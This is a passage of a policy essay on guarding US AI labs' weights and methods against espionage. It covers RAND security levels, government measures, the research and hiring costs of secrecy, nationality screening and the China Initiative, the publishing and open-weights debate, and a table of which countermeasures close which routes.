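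Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 recommended RAND's levels for future models, up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. The company said the benefit would depend on other developers doing the same. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed security controls without naming a RAND level. None of the three companies claimed in these documents that it could stop an insider with the full backing of a foreign state.

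Perhaps nobody can reach SL5 yet. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought it was out of reach and that achieving it would require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for that level. It assumes attackers with expertise years ahead of anything public.

All these levels concern weights, which a lab can keep in a few well-guarded places. However, a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though labs would probably scale this back. Methods are harder to protect. A later RAND report defines five similar levels for algorithmic secrets, which it calls "far harder to contain" because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A lab could therefore reach SL4 for its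 weights while a new employee could still learn its best training method by talking to colleagues.

### What the government has done

In April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to the heads of nine AI companies. They asked about vetting and monitoring, how many people could access model weights, and whether the company would tell the government about a theft. They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and which jobs, if any, were closed to them. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) gives the deadline for replies as 26 May. None of the companies seems to have published a reply.

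Some of these questions would produce useful information. If a company said that 3,000 people had access to its weights, twice as many as a year earlier, Congress would learn something about the risk from insiders of every nationality. But Congress could not tell from the number of Chinese employees how many, if any, were spies. The senators' main example was Ding's conviction, which still included economic espionage when they wrote.

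In June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, a deadline that passed in early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The help may include intelligence about threats, simulated attacks, better security for data centres and help with vetting staff. Vetting help could be valuable because the government may know things about an applicant that no company could find out. But companies can decline, and the memorandum doesn't specify what officials may tell an employer or how an applicant could challenge a mistake.

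The Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023, with teams in more than ten cities. Its job was to stop hostile states from illegally acquiring advanced American technology, according to the Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to The New York Times, though the date is unclear. *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, a 2026 review by the law firm Steptoe, still described it as a maturing programme. The review also noted that by March the Treasury had imposed the first sanctions under a 2022 law against the theft of American intellectual property, so some enforcement continued.

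The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026, using the administration's name for AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that it will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI. *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (J News Network, 2026) reports that its targets include foreign states, fraudsters and criminal gangs. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced the guidance that prosecutors will use to judge whether AI companies have adequate internal controls. The announcement mentions live monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI agents may do, but not espionage or insiders. The task force therefore doesn't look like a direct replacement for the strike force, though it may still bring cases about stolen technology.

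Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee at its July hearing that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, Defense One reported. Most of the government's measures for AI companies since then are voluntary or apply only after a theft.

### Slower research and fewer recruits

Aschenbrenner wants much stricter security but accepts that it would slow research. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that a 10 percent slowdown could hurt a single company competing with less careful ones. But he thought the country would be better off if every lab accepted the slowdown, because research at 90 percent of full speed is worth more than an advantage that China steals immediately.

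Whether he is right depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. Suppose first that a Chinese lab can only copy, and is always four months behind. Secrecy that slows the American lab then slows the Chinese lab too. If secrecy also lengthens the delay from four months to about four and a half, the American lead in ability stays as large as before, and a delay longer than that increases the lead.

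Now suppose the Chinese lab makes all its progress independently. The American lab loses 1.2 months a year by working at 90 percent of its former speed, while the Chinese lab loses nothing. After three years, the American lab has lost 3.6 months of its four-month lead. Real Chinese labs combine the two cases, but they have invented enough of their own methods that the second can't be ignored. The 10 percent slowdown is an illustration, since nobody has published a measurement of how much secrecy slows research inside an AI lab.

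The leaders of the Manhattan Project faced the same choice. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to let scientists there discuss each other's problems at a weekly colloquium. The openness probably helped them finish the bomb sooner, but it also made spying easier for Klaus Fuchs.

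Wartime patents provide better evidence. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 American inventions that the government ordered kept secret during the Second World War. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), he found that secrecy did keep sensitive technology out of public view. But affected companies moved their patenting into other fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960, and other inventors built less on the hidden work. An AI lab's staff can still use its secret methods internally, so the effect on the lab itself should be smaller, though the loss to everyone else could be similar.

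Secrecy makes hiring harder too, because researchers build reputations by publishing. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared job offers made to biologists and estimated that they accepted about 25 percent less pay from employers that let them take part in open science. The Financial Times reported that some staff left Google DeepMind over its publication rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless recruited very strong teams while publishing little about their methods, so high pay and access to compute can evidently compensate researchers for publishing much less.

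### Screening by nationality

The senators asked about jobs that Chinese nationals may not hold. Such restrictions could violate the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The act has an exception for jobs in which federal law or a presidential order imposes a security requirement, but most work at AI labs is unclassified. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that requiring American citizenship is not always discrimination by national origin, but an employer that accepts every foreign nationality except one would have a much weaker defence.

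Export law gives companies a lawful reason to ask about citizenship. If a company shows certain controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California, the government can treat this as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence. But the way a company asks can still break the law. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on immigrants.

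Nationality is also a poor way to find spies. In the earlier example of a company with five agents among 5,000 employees, imagine that 750 employees are Chinese citizens, including four of the agents. Dismissing all 750 would remove four agents and 746 innocent people, and leave the fifth agent in place. If agents are spread at random within each group, the average number of agents among the 2,000 people who know a secret would fall from about 2 to 0.5. Cutting that group to 50 people would have lowered the average to 0.05 without dismissing anyone. These numbers are invented, but I deliberately chose them so that most of the agents are Chinese citizens.

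A ban would do US labs a lot of harm. Researchers with a first degree from China wrote about a third of the US share of papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Many of them are American citizens or plan to stay, and a company that drives them away can't stop them from using their skills elsewhere.

American security measures once did much to drive a rocket scientist to China. Qian Xuesen, who was born in China, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. He spent five years under restrictions, while officials feared that he would take his knowledge to China. He left for China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile programme.

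### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft that benefited China. It soon began charging academics with hiding from American agencies that they had Chinese jobs or funding, which is a different offence. Guo, Aloe and Hao examined the programme for *MIT Technology Review* in December 2021. They found 77 cases and 148 defendants, of whom 130, or 88 percent, were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both trade secret theft and economic espionage.

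Several of the academic cases failed. A jury could not agree on whether Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, had hidden his links to a Chinese university, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, spent a year under indictment before prosecutors dropped their case in January 2022. They had learned that the Department of Energy had not required him to disclose the connections at issue.

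The programme also caught a real spy, Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who had tried to obtain aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. Belgian police arrested him in 2018, an Ohio jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage in 2021, and he received 20 years in prison. In this good example of successful counterintelligence, the company and the FBI worked together on one suspect whose conduct gave them a reason to investigate.

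Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's national security division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no evidence that racial bias drove the prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases under this name had created a harmful perception of bias. In September 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to revive the initiative, but the bill did not become law.

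Surveys suggest that the fear spread far beyond the people whom prosecutors charged. In a 2021 survey that Li and Lee published with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, 51 percent of scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of other scientists. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Xie, Lin and colleagues, reports that 72 percent of the 1,304 academics of Chinese descent surveyed did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61 percent had thought about leaving. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving does not mean that someone will leave.

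The same study also followed scientists' affiliations in published papers, which avoids that problem. Departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China must account for some of the increase. Established AI researchers seem to have been less affected, since 87 of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 were still in the United States in 2025.

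If a new secrecy programme led even a few frontier researchers to move to Chinese labs, they could easily take more know-how with them than the programme protected.

### Should labs publish less?

Vinod Khosla's comparison with the Manhattan Project is one argument against openness. In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years, because AI would become too powerful to give away. Barnett and Scher warn that the open release of highly capable models could help malicious people develop biological weapons. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that if every lab knows the same methods, the race is closer and the leader has less room to slow down for safety.

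Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the best-known reply in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). Like Marc Andreessen, he thought hostile states could steal closed models anyway, so keeping models closed would deprive universities and small companies of them while doing little to stop China. That conclusion requires theft to be both easy and frequent, and the public evidence supports only the claim that it is easy. Meta itself released a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

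Two other arguments for openness don't depend on espionage. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should ask how much danger an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines and other software. For many kinds of misuse, they found too little research to answer that. Williams (2026) makes the second argument, about competition, in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warning that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If American companies stop releasing weights, people who want a model they can run themselves will use a Chinese one.

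Publishing papers and releasing weights have different effects, though these arguments often treat them as the same. Anyone who downloads weights gets a working model at once, but someone who reads a paper still needs compute, data and skilled engineers to build one. Withholding a paper therefore does the most harm to people who have those things, including other American labs.

Withholding papers would also do less to slow Chinese labs than it once would have. Of the eight techniques whose spread between labs is easiest to date, three came from DeepSeek, three from Moonshot, one from Nvidia and one from Keller Jordan before he joined OpenAI. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These eight are only a selection, and they build on older work that Google and OpenAI did publish. But the three companies have already stopped publishing most of what a competitor would want, and techniques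 have kept spreading from other sources. To stop that spread, the US government would have to restrict universities, Nvidia and independent researchers as well, and it would still have no power over DeepSeek.

Secrecy also makes spying more rewarding. If a lab keeps a method secret for a year instead of publishing it after four months, an insider who knows the method has something more valuable to sell. A lab that publishes less therefore needs better protection against insiders.

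### Which routes each measure closes

Most security measures affect only one or two of the routes by which knowledge travels:

| Measure | Insiders | Hacking | Job changes | Papers and open weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Limiting who knows each method | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Access logs and download alerts | Files, not memories | Partly | Files, not memories | No | No |
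| Travel and contact advice | Partly | Slightly | No | No | No |
| Withholding papers and weights | No | No | No | Yes, for that lab's work | No |
| Checking and limiting customers | No | No | No | No | Partly |

Limiting who knows each method probably has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks of these measures, because it reduces both what a spy can steal and what an honest employee can take to a new job. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so companies there have few other ways to stop departing employees from taking know-how with them. A lab can introduce such limits without screening staff by birthplace, though they will slow its work somewhat.

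The right measure also depends on how labs' work is being copied. The White House's April complaint was mainly about distillation, which needs only customer accounts, although the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described it as being about foreigners breaking into American networks. Even perfect employee screening would not reduce distillation. To do that, a lab can check who its customers are, limit how much each account may use and show less of a model's reasoning. Honest customers would then face more identity checks and see less of how the model reached its answer.
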